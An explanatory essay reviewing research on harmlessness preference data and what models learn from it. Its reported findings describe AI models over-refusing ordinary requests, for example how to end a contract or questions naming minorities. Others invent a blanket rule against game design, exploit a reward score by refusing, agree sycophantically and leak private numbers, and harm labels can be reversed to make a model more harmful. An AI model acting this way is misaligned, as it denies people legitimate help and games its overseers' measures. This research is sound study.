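High agreement can come from shared morality, shared taste or shared training. To test for training, a developer could give the same pairs to people who have never seen the rating guide. If agreement on safety labels dropped from 82% to 60%, the guide would account for most of the agreement above chance. If agreement hardly changed, the raters probably already shared a standard. To test for taste, the developer could then rewrite the answers to make the refusal curt and the harmful instructions charming. This should weaken agreement based on taste but mostly preserve agreement based on moral attitudes or beliefs about harm.

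Low agreement can come from differences in taste, moral disputes, different factual beliefs or non-attitudes. Repeating the question is the cheapest way to detect non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that the rater can't just remember her answer. For a task with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

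Raters who repeat their choices have a stable preference, but it could still be a taste. A further test is whether a rater's choices on related cases are consistent. Someone who objects to B because it violates the partner's privacy should also object to instructions for tracking the partner's phone or opening his post, whatever the style of the answer, while someone who dislikes B's tone should object to other answers with the same tone, including harmless ones. If one rater consistently rejects answers that violate privacy, whatever their style, another consistently accepts them, and the two still disagree after seeing the same evidence about consequences, their disagreement is most likely moral. The earlier questions about conviction and error could then confirm this.

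Consistency checks can't reveal every problem. A rater who always takes "harmful" to mean "against the law" will give the same labels when asked again and apply the same standard to every case, and she may agree closely with others who read the word as she does. For the most thorough check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the question and reached their judgments.

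## What audits found in the harmless data

Agreement rates measure how consistently raters choose, but not the quality of the answers they choose between. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset marks the less harmful answer in each red-teaming pair as preferred. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of these preferred answers, a tenth of the total. Fewer than one in eight were answers a developer would want an assistant to give.

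### What the preferred answers were like

The researchers read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories and then applied it to the larger sample.

| Category | Share | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | The assistant refuses on grounds of safety, or explains why the subject is harmful | A user calls old people dirty and a burden, and the assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it |
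| Unhelpful | 44.5% | The assistant writes nonsense, repeats the request, fails to understand it or asks for more information | A user asks for a list of perverse words, and the assistant prints a placeholder instead of a word |
| Harmful | 43.7% | The assistant complies with the request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority | A user asks how to employ an immigrant illegally, and the assistant suggests buying a slave online |

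Raters preferred the harmful answers because the alternatives were worse. In one pair, a user who says he is a detective asks whether he could pin a murder on a homeless man. In the preferred answer, the assistant asks whether he is sure, and whether he has any homeless friends he could choose instead. In the rejected answer, it suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", since anyone who assumes the preferred answer is harmless will think the rater endorsed it.

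Part of this follows from the design of the red-teaming task, in which conversations tended to get worse. In the immigrant example, the assistant had already offered to help break the law before it mentioned slaves. If the auditors sometimes counted harm in these earlier turns, 43.7% is too high for the final answers alone.

The categories also leave some cases unclear. A request for more information counts as a failure, though it can be a sensible reply to an ambiguous question. A good answer to an innocent question doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

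The auditors read each conversation once, then had 400 read again to check their consistency. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50, which they call moderate. With categories of these sizes, the two readings matched about 70% of the time. The totals for each category hardly changed, although the published counts for one of the readings add up to 413 rather than 400. In one disputed case, the assistant said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one reader thought harmful and the other acceptable. The auditors had the same difficulty as the raters they were checking, so the exact percentages matter less than the broad result that good refusals were rare.

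They found a much better mix in a small test set from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for evaluating language models. Of its 58 conversations about harm, 62% were acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

### What workers took "harmful" to cover

The workers' prompts show how differently they understood "harmful". Some workers asked how to rape someone or rob a gas station. Others talked about farts, or asked whether time only flows forward or what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into ten groups: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and a group they called irrelevant.

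The dataset has no label for severity, so a choice between two remarks about soup has the same weight in training as a choice between two answers about rape. The two choices probably also reflect different kinds of judgment. A worker comparing two answers about rape probably has a moral view of them. Between two jokes about farts, she may only be picking the one she finds less crude, and she may have no view at all about the soup.

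Chehbouni and colleagues object to grouping all these problems into one "safety bundle" and recommend treating each separately, with the relevant expertise. Leaked addresses, advice on theft and contempt for Muslims may each need a different remedy. This objection applies less to BeaverTails, which has separate categories of harm.

The helpfulness and red-teaming parts of HH-RLHF also have little subject matter in common. The helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, and the red-teaming ones about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol. The auditors searched both parts for recurring topics and found only one in common, the ordinary back-and-forth between user and assistant.

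The auditors also searched the prompts for 50 terms for groups of people and found them unevenly spread. "Old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming part. A model trained on both parts could therefore learn to treat a mention of Muslims as a reason to refuse, even though no rater had expressed that opinion.

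### What three small models learned

To test whether models learn such associations, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these old, small models because none had had much safety training, so any refusals would probably come from HH-RLHF. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

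The researchers trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness comparisons, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset without the prompts that contained any of the 50 terms. They then gave every version 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones from a test called XSTest and collected 25 answers to each prompt.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
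|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harm labels made all three models refuse many more unsafe prompts. The models refused unsafe prompts about two to three times as often as safe ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart to some extent, rather than just to refuse more often. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-2 toxic sentences to continue, 25 times each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 54% with the helpfulness data to 16% with the full data.

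But many of the refusals look like the failures in the preferred answers. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologised and said it didn't understand the question, while the version trained only on the helpfulness data answered it. GPT-2 trained on the full data used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness version. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their figures include both principled refusals and confused replies.

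To test the effect of group names, the researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe questions. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Since the questions were otherwise the same, the difference must come from the terms. Models trained on the filtered data refused less often for almost every term, which supports the idea that the dataset had taught the models the association.

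But the filter probably did more than remove that association. On XSTest, it lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe and unsafe prompts by about the same amount, and it made little difference to Pythia's refusals of safe prompts. Larger models that handle context better might not learn the same shortcuts.

This experiment shows how a moral choice can teach a model something that isn't moral. Suppose a worker asks a racist question and marks the racist answer as more harmful because she thinks it degrades people. Her objection may be moral, but the comparison used to train the model shows only that an answer without content beat one with content after a prompt that named a minority. If the model learns to avoid the subject, people from that minority get worse service, which the worker might also condemn.

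The audit also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the original Anthropic work. About half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chehbouni and colleagues complain that researchers have come to treat it as inevitable. Some requests, such as one for help with a murder, do force a choice between the two. But refusing to explain how to end a contract protects no one, so this failure comes from the training and not from a conflict between values.

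### Looking for values in the answers

Other researchers have tried to describe what the preferred answers have in common. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five annotators assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. The values came from journals in philosophy and in the study of science and technology. The annotators' agreement on a trial set of 200 items was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

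Information seeking accounted for 37% of the items and wisdom or knowledge for 31%. Justice and the rights of people and animals came last, with 3%. These percentages reflect what users asked more than what raters cared about. For example, the annotators labeled a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as wisdom. They labeled a request to buy a slave as justice and rights, although the assistant only asked whether the user was sure.

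Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier to apply the same seven values to the whole dataset. If raters favoured some values over others, the preferred and rejected answers should differ, but they came out almost identical:

| Value | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

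Values may still have played a part in the choices. The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last answer, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that this shared part averages about 155 tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides text). The classifier read at most 128. If it kept the beginning of each text, as is usual, it often never reached the answers that the rater compared.

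The annotators noticed unethical answers among the preferred ones. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggested redefining the word "woman". A single label for the value at stake can't show whether an answer respects or violates that value.

### Which features predict a choice

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, asked what a reward model learns from the dataset. They had GPT-4 label all 321,600 conversations for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, which a developer wants the model to learn. The rest were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence, a positive tone or a refusal, which the model may learn by accident.

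One audit compared two published reward models, one trained on three datasets and a later one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. For each model, it estimated how much each feature of an answer added to the score, with the prompt and other features held constant. Being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the earlier model. In the later one, it raised the score by 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

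The data shifted the reward model toward harmlessness and away from fine writing. But the later model also rewarded refusals and a positive tone, even between answers that GPT-4 rated equally harmless. One would expect a model to learn such surface features from preferred answers that so often fail to engage.

However, GPT-4 applied a narrow definition of harmlessness. According to an appendix to *SEAL*, it was instructed to judge whether a response was "harmless to the human", meaning the user. Under a literal reading, advice on reading a partner's messages could count as harmless because it harms the partner rather than the user. GPT-4 marked breaches of privacy separately, but the instructions included no general question about harm to other people.

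The later reward model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues found that GPT-4, when it had a preference, agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. They suggest that the raters' choices were noisy in many of the difficult pairs. The models may also share a view of harm that the raters reject, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is correct.

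GPT-4's marks favored neither answer on the target features in 73% of all pairs, partly because the marks were only yes or no. Two robbery plans would both count as harmful even if one were far worse. But the researchers also read pairs themselves and confirmed that the answers are often hard to distinguish. In one pair where neither answer is obviously more harmful, a user asks about shooting at a Chinese flag. One answer is that he should find another way to express himself, and the other is that he should stop asking about the United States government.

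Revel and colleagues tested the influence of style by having a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model then matched the original choice 71% of the time instead of 74%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13%. This effect is small and applies only to the reward model, since no raters judged the reworded pairs.

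Researchers who choose the features beforehand can miss preferences they didn't think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find them instead. The algorithm represents each answer in a pair as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each kind in words. The researchers then estimate how much each difference changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

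In HH-RLHF, an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing is 14 percentage points less likely to win. An answer that gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions is 7 points more likely to win, and one that expresses uncertainty or deflects the question is 14 points less likely. That last result seems to contradict Chehbouni and her colleagues, who found many evasive answers, probably because the figures cover all of HH-RLHF and nearly three-quarters of its comparisons are about helpfulness.

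The HH-RLHF raters preferred refusals, but on LMArena, a website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer, a refusal lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. The two datasets differ in prompts, models and people, but the contrast fits the idea that the task determines much of what a preference label records. The HH-RLHF raters also tended to reject jokes and informal language, while Reddit users favoured them, which looks more like a difference in taste or manners than in morality.

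Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can only record a preference about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers help to frame the homeless man, a rater who thinks that framing him is wrong has no way to register that in the harm label. When one answer refuses, the feature they found combines the wording of the refusal with the decision not to help, so the raters may have cared about either.

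### A dataset with no question about harm

UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, is a useful contrast because its raw scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not harm. A widely used version combines these scores to label one answer to each prompt as preferred and another as rejected. In a test of 500 of these pairs reported in *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a safety score trained on BeaverTails agreed 45.2% of the time.

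The paper presents this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. The evidence for that is weak, since 45.2% is 226 of 500 pairs and chance would give about 250. In most everyday requests, it may be that neither answer is dangerous, which leaves a safety score little to measure. The result does show that labels for general quality are a poor substitute for a judgment about harm. Anthropic asked about harm separately, so its data include a record of that judgment, however crude, which UltraFeedback lacks.

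### Why a less bad answer can still be a moral choice

A label can be moral even when both answers were bad, because people often make moral choices between bad options. A juror who thinks two sentences are both too harsh can still have a moral reason for preferring the shorter one. Similarly, a rater who picked the hesitant answer to the detective may have been appalled by both answers and thought hesitation was at least better than a second false accusation.

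A rater who chose a nonsensical answer may still have cared. If the alternative was a list of slurs, she may have preferred nonsense because she objected to the slurs. She could also have reasoned, without any moral feeling, that nonsense can't hurt anyone, or she may just have disliked reading the slurs. The audits describe the answers, not the raters' reasons, so any of these explanations is possible.

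These findings do weaken a different claim, that a score fitted to the harm labels measures moral quality. The score may track whatever usually separates the less harmful answer from the more harmful one, which in this dataset includes apologies, incomprehension and certain topics. The percentages also cover only preferred answers, so they don't show how often raters chose nonsense over a good refusal. Those cases would be the most informative, because a rater who values a reasoned objection should prefer it to nonsense, while one who only wants to avoid harm might have no preference.

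### When errors average out

A developer could reply that not every label needs to be right. Suppose 63% of the labels are right, the rate at which Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers, and the errors are independent. In 100 pairs that pose the same kind of choice, the majority of labels would then be right more than 99% of the time. The rise in refusals of unsafe prompts and the shift in the reward model's scores both suggest that the labels contain a useful signal despite the errors.

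But averaging removes only random errors, not the effect of features that regularly accompany the right choice. Suppose that when only one of two red-teaming answers contains the word "sorry", that answer wins 80% of the time, and that every label is correct. A model that relied on the word alone would score answers containing it higher by ln 4, about 1.4. More data of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. The model would still give the answer with "sorry" an 80% chance of winning if the question were a safe one about a contract.

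An apology without an answer usually loses in the helpfulness comparisons, which helps counter the harmlessness data's bias toward such replies. The helpfulness comparisons help most with prompts like the ones they contain, such as requests for recipes. A harmless question about Muslims looks more like a red-teaming prompt, so the model is more likely to refuse it by mistake. To correct this, a developer needs different pairs, such as responses to innocent questions about the same groups and reasoned refusals compared with empty ones.

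Averaging also assumes that there is a right answer for the labels to converge on. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that safety labels lack a clear ground truth and that raters' backgrounds affect them. If 60% of raters think an assistant should refuse to discuss a contested subject and 40% think refusing is itself wrong, a larger sample gives a better estimate of the split but doesn't show which side is mistaken.

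## What models trained on separated data learn

If harm labels contain a useful signal despite their errors, testing models trained on them should reveal it. Researchers have tested such models on helpfulness comparisons, answers from unfamiliar systems, and questions about right and wrong. These tests are better evidence of what models learn from the labels than of why raters chose those labels.

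### Worse than guessing

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on eleven mixtures of the HH-RLHF data, from all helpfulness labels to all harm labels in steps of 10%. Every mixture had about 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain differences between the models. Models trained on only one kind of label scored far below 50% on the other.

If helpfulness and harmlessness were independent, like the sweetness and saltiness of soup, this would not happen. Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the less harmful one, and let *a* be how often a model trained on helpfulness labels finds the more helpful answer. If its mistakes have nothing to do with harm, its accuracy on harm labels is

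$$ap+(1-a)(1-p)$$

When the two qualities are independent, *p* is 0.5 and the model matches 50% of the harm labels, however good it is at judging helpfulness. If the model finds the more helpful answer 75% of the time but matches only 30% of the harm labels, *p* must be 0.1, so the more helpful answer is the more harmful one in 90% of pairs. Reversing this model's choices would predict the harm labels fairly well, with 70% accuracy.

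A worker can use the same standard in both tasks and still produce opposite labels, because Anthropic's dataset marks her pick as preferred in the helpfulness task and as rejected in red-teaming. Suppose she ignored the question each task posed and always picked the answer that did more of what she had asked. Her helpfulness labels would favor the more compliant answer, and her red-teaming labels would favor the less compliant one.

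At Peking University, by contrast, raters ranked the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A rater who ignored the difference between the two questions would rank the answers the same way both times. If she ranks B (the instructions for reading a partner's messages) first for helpfulness and A (the refusal) first for harmlessness, she must have responded to the difference, though perhaps only by applying the guidelines.

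### How one model can satisfy both labels

Mixing the two kinds of label largely repaired the problem, especially in large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first work out which kind of conversation it is scoring and then score the answer accordingly. In the simplest version, let *e*(*y*) be how fully answer *y* does what the user asked in prompt *x*. The score could be

$$r(x,y)=g(x)\,e(y)$$

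where *g*(*x*) is 1 for an ordinary request and −1 for a dangerous one. If a model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, the helpfulness labels push it to reward compliance and the harm labels push it to penalise compliance, so the lessons cancel out. A model that can tell them apart can learn both.

This would explain why larger models did better. When the researchers gave harm labels ten times their usual weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

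Recognising a red-team prompt takes little training. The researchers used a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, to measure how far each prompt lay from typical helpfulness prompts. Without any red-team examples, the best version placed a red-team prompt farther away than a helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten red-team examples, the figure rose to 94%. The version that uses no red-team examples detects unfamiliarity rather than wrongness, so it might also pick out a harmless request on an odd subject.

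A reward model could therefore do well on both kinds of label with a rule such as "do what the user asks unless the request looks dangerous". It would give answer A the higher score if requests for a partner's messages resembled the red-team prompts, and B if they didn't. The partner's interests would affect the scores only through that resemblance.

Adding another task does not always create this conflict. Large reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness labels, harm labels and comparisons of summaries did as well on each as models trained separately. Good summaries are usually helpful, whereas a good response to someone asking how to commit a burglary is often unhelpful.

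### Training with two labels or one

The largest published change in behaviour comes from Safe RLHF, which trains for helpfulness while limiting the average harmfulness score. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way for three rounds, and the share of its answers that raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round, researchers also searched for prompts that exposed the model's weaknesses and added them to the training data.

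In human comparisons, the trained model led Alpaca-7B by 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. Since it also became more helpful, it did not become more harmless simply by refusing everything.

But the test measured success by the standard used in training. Its prompts included some written for the 14 categories of harm in the raters' checklist and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, and the project's own raters judged the answers. A similar procedure with a checklist about spelling could have reduced spelling mistakes by a similar amount. The result is good evidence that the model learned the checklist from the labels, whatever the raters thought of it.

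Training on one overall preference improved harmlessness much less, but that version also lacked safety labels and a cost model, and it used ordinary RLHF instead of a moving penalty. Any of these differences could have caused part of the gap, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking two questions.

Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison with PKU-SafeRLHF, using three models built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. Each cell below gives the trained model's win rate against its starting model, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

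| Starting model | BeaverTails, two labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, one label | PKU-SafeRLHF, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained with two labels did better than models trained with one in every case, by an average of about five percentage points for helpfulness and four for harmlessness. For Alpaca 1, the gain in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. Here too, the training method changed along with the labels.

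Training with a single label from the newer dataset also gave better results on all six measures than training with two labels from BeaverTails. Better data, or data that suited the model being trained, evidently mattered more than separation. The newer dataset includes answers from all three models, while BeaverTails includes answers only from the first generation.

Training on a single overall preference label made the models much more harmless, so raters probably took harm into account when choosing. But the instructions for that label combined several criteria, so this result doesn't show that raters put harm first on their own.

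### Other people's standards of harm

Bai and colleagues' reward model learned something about harm that applied beyond Anthropic's own red-teaming. They tested it on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a few thousand conversations from another project in which each AI reply was already labelled as harmful or not. The model gave significantly lower scores to the replies labelled harmful, even though the conversations were probably quite unlike its training data.

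The reward model generalized less reliably to honesty. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another team. Its three most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The model scored a polished answer with factual errors far above one that admitted ignorance, although some workers had been advised to treat confident errors as harmful.

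Ji and colleagues tested whether their cost model's zero point matched human judgment. Human annotators graded answers for safety, with 3 or lower meaning unsafe, and the cost score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4. This is better evidence than a correct ranking because it shows that the model learned where unacceptable answers begin, as well as which answers are worse. However, the annotators may have applied the same project guidelines as the people who labeled the training data.

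Other developers define harm differently. On the PKU-SafeRLHF data, a classifier trained on the project's labels flagged 94% of the answers that raters had called unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 87%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 5%, though 96% of the answers it flagged were unsafe by the raters' standard. The tool covered far fewer kinds of harm, which helps explain its low rate. Neither that rate nor the 94% shows whether a classifier has learned morality.

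### An ethics test with one right answer

Asking a model whether an act is wrong is a more demanding test, because the model has to judge someone's conduct rather than an assistant's reply. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them on the comparisons with either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO).

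| Test | Task | Average result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Say whether each of 983 wrong acts is morally wrong | Acts wrongly called acceptable fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and 40.3% with DPO |
| Stereotypes | Say whether it agrees with each of 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% |
| Truthfulness | Choose the correct answer to 817 questions | Accuracy fell by about a quarter |
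| Privacy | Withhold personal details after being told to keep them private | Leaks rose by 12% |
| Toxicity | Complete an unfinished sentence | No clear change |

Li and colleagues take the ethics result as support for their view that ethics is the quality that best matches this dataset. One question is whether it was wrong for someone to squint at another student's exam paper. Cheating in an exam differs from the bomb recipes and insults of red-teaming, so a real improvement on such questions would suggest that the model had learned more than how to refuse.

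However, every act in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer was always "Yes". In the stereotype test, "Yes" meant agreeing with an insult. A model that became more likely to say "Yes" to any question would do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test, which is what happened. The share of "Yes" answers rose from 43% to about 60% in one test and at least doubled in the other.

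The researchers suggest that training, especially on helpfulness comparisons, made the models more likely to agree with users. They use this to explain the stereotype result, but it could also explain much of the ethics result. The test needed innocent acts as well as wrong ones. A trained model that condemned 60% of both would have learned nothing about the difference, but the gain in ethics would be much more convincing if it condemned 60% of the wrong acts and 20% of the innocent ones.

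The privacy test comes closest to the dispute over answers A and B. Each model received several people's phone numbers and an instruction that phone numbers are private, and a user then asked for one. Training made the models more likely to reveal it. Anyone who objects to reading a partner's messages would presumably object to this too, so any objections to privacy violations in the harm labels did not carry over.

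Blaming the harm labels alone would be unfair, because Li and colleagues trained on both halves of the data together, and the helpfulness half teaches a model to give users what they request. To separate the two effects, they would have needed versions trained on each half. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues could attribute the extra refusals to the harm data because it included a version trained only on helpfulness data.

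Most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes came from training the models to imitate preferred answers, before they had seen any comparisons. At that stage, a model sees the answers raters picked but not the ones they rejected. Many of the picked answers were only less bad than the alternative, and the training left out the raters' disapproval of the worse answer.

The toxicity result probably has a similar explanation. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Comparing the two teaches a model to be a little less toxic, but imitating the preferred answers also means imitating the toxic ones among them. The researchers think these effects roughly offset each other.

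They also estimated how much each training example contributed to the results. One example they highlighted, a question about stealing an identity with an answer that recommends malware, worked against the improvement in ethics by their estimate. The same method could show whether helpfulness or harm comparisons had more influence on each test, and it would take less compute than training more models.

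### Turning harmlessness up, down and around

Developers can also treat harmlessness as a setting to adjust after training. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on the harm labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and another on the same labels reversed, so that the more harmful answer was preferred. They subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's to get a preference vector, a list of changes that should make a model more harmless. They made a helpfulness vector in the same way.

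If θ stands for a model's parameters and φ for a vector, the adjusted model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_1\,\phi_{\text{helpful}}+\eta_2\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The developer chooses η₁ and η₂. Setting η₂ to 1 adds the full harmlessness vector to the model, setting it to 0 adds none, and setting it to −1 subtracts the vector. The researchers tried five values of each coefficient between −1 and 1 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores changed smoothly in the expected directions.

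Harm labels can therefore teach a model to be harmful as effectively as they teach it to be harmless. A label shows only which of two responses is worse, and the developer decides which one to train the model toward. Dai and colleagues warned that someone could reverse the objectives of their published data in this way.

Being able to adjust how strongly a model favours harmless answers doesn't show that the raters had no moral attitudes. The researchers propose the same adjustment for how wordy an answer is, which is plainly a matter of taste. The method works on any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, so its success rules out purely random choices but otherwise doesn't favour any of the five readings over another.

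### Recognising harm and refusing to answer

A model can recognise that a request is dangerous and still comply, as it does when the harmlessness vector works backwards. It can also refuse without recognising any danger, like the models in the audit that apologised when asked how to end a contract. Counting only refusals can't show whether a model learned about harm from the harm labels or just learned to decline.

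Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on this by making their vectors in two ways, one using DPO and the other using reinforcement learning. They scored the harmlessness of the answers with a published cost model and used GPT-4o to count how often each model refused harmless factual questions.

| Model | Harmlessness score, DPO | Refusals, DPO | Harmlessness score, reinforcement learning | Refusals, reinforcement learning |
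|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.59 | 16.4% | 5.48 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 10.1% | 5.93 | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.47 | 26.3% | 3.11 | 82.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised every model's harmlessness score, but it also made the models refuse most of the harmless questions. The researchers suspect that this kind of training exploits flaws in the score, since a flat refusal alone can get a good score. The scores and the refusals come from different sets of questions, so we can't tell from the table how much of each improvement was due to refusing.

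Part of the trouble is that Bai and colleagues' model learned very little from harm labels about what a good person would say. They wanted an assistant that would act like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But red-teaming conversations tended to get worse, so such answers were rare after the first turn.

The harmlessness vector can also make a model object too broadly. In one published example, a user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. With both vectors added, the model replies that nobody can design a game with any cruel behaviour, even simulated. This goes beyond the model's usual refusals by stating a general principle, one that would rule out many crime films and that few people would accept.

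A researcher could test whether harmlessness labels change a model's judgments about harm or only its refusals. With only the harmlessness vector applied, the researcher would ask the model whether reading a partner's messages is likely to hurt someone and then, in a new conversation, ask for help doing it. If strengthening the vector increased refusals but didn't change the answers about harm, training on the labels would have changed the model's behavior but not its judgment. If the answers also changed, the researcher could add a case in which the partner agrees to share the messages. If the model still predicted harm, it would be reacting to the topic.

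### What a successful transfer would prove

Suppose a model trained only on harm labels became much better at telling wrong acts from innocent ones. That task involves no request to refuse, so the improvement would be evidence that the model had learned more than a style of refusal, but it would not show that the raters had judged morally.

A model can learn to predict moral verdicts from labels that recorded something else. If raters clicked on whichever answer disgusted them more, their labels would often match the verdicts of people who object on principle, because many wrongs are also disgusting. The language model has also already learned a great deal about right and wrong from text before it is trained on any labels, and training on disgust might make it draw more on that knowledge.

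A good experiment needs to compare harm labels with another kind of label. The researcher could show the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, asking one which answer is more harmful and the other which they like less, and then train a copy of the model on each set of labels. Suppose the model starts at 60% accuracy on a balanced ethics test and reaches 70% after training on the dislike labels and 71% after training on the harm labels. Training on dislike would then give nearly all the improvement that training on harm does. If the figures were 61% and 71%, the harm labels would have added something the dislike labels lack, though it might be a factual belief about consequences rather than a moral attitude.

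To distinguish a factual belief from a moral attitude, the test should include acts that are wrong without causing much suffering, such as breaking a promise to someone who never finds out. It should also include harmful acts that many people think are permissible, such as winning a customer from a struggling rival. A model that has learned only to predict suffering should do badly on both.

A failure would be even harder to interpret. The raters may have cared about privacy while a small model learned only that certain words go with rejected answers. Training on the helpfulness labels may have overridden what the model learned from the harm labels, or a forced choice between "Yes" and "No" may have failed to show what the model could have explained in a sentence. Before blaming the raters, a researcher should give them the same ethics test. If the raters answer well and the model didn't,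 the moral content was lost during labeling, training or testing.
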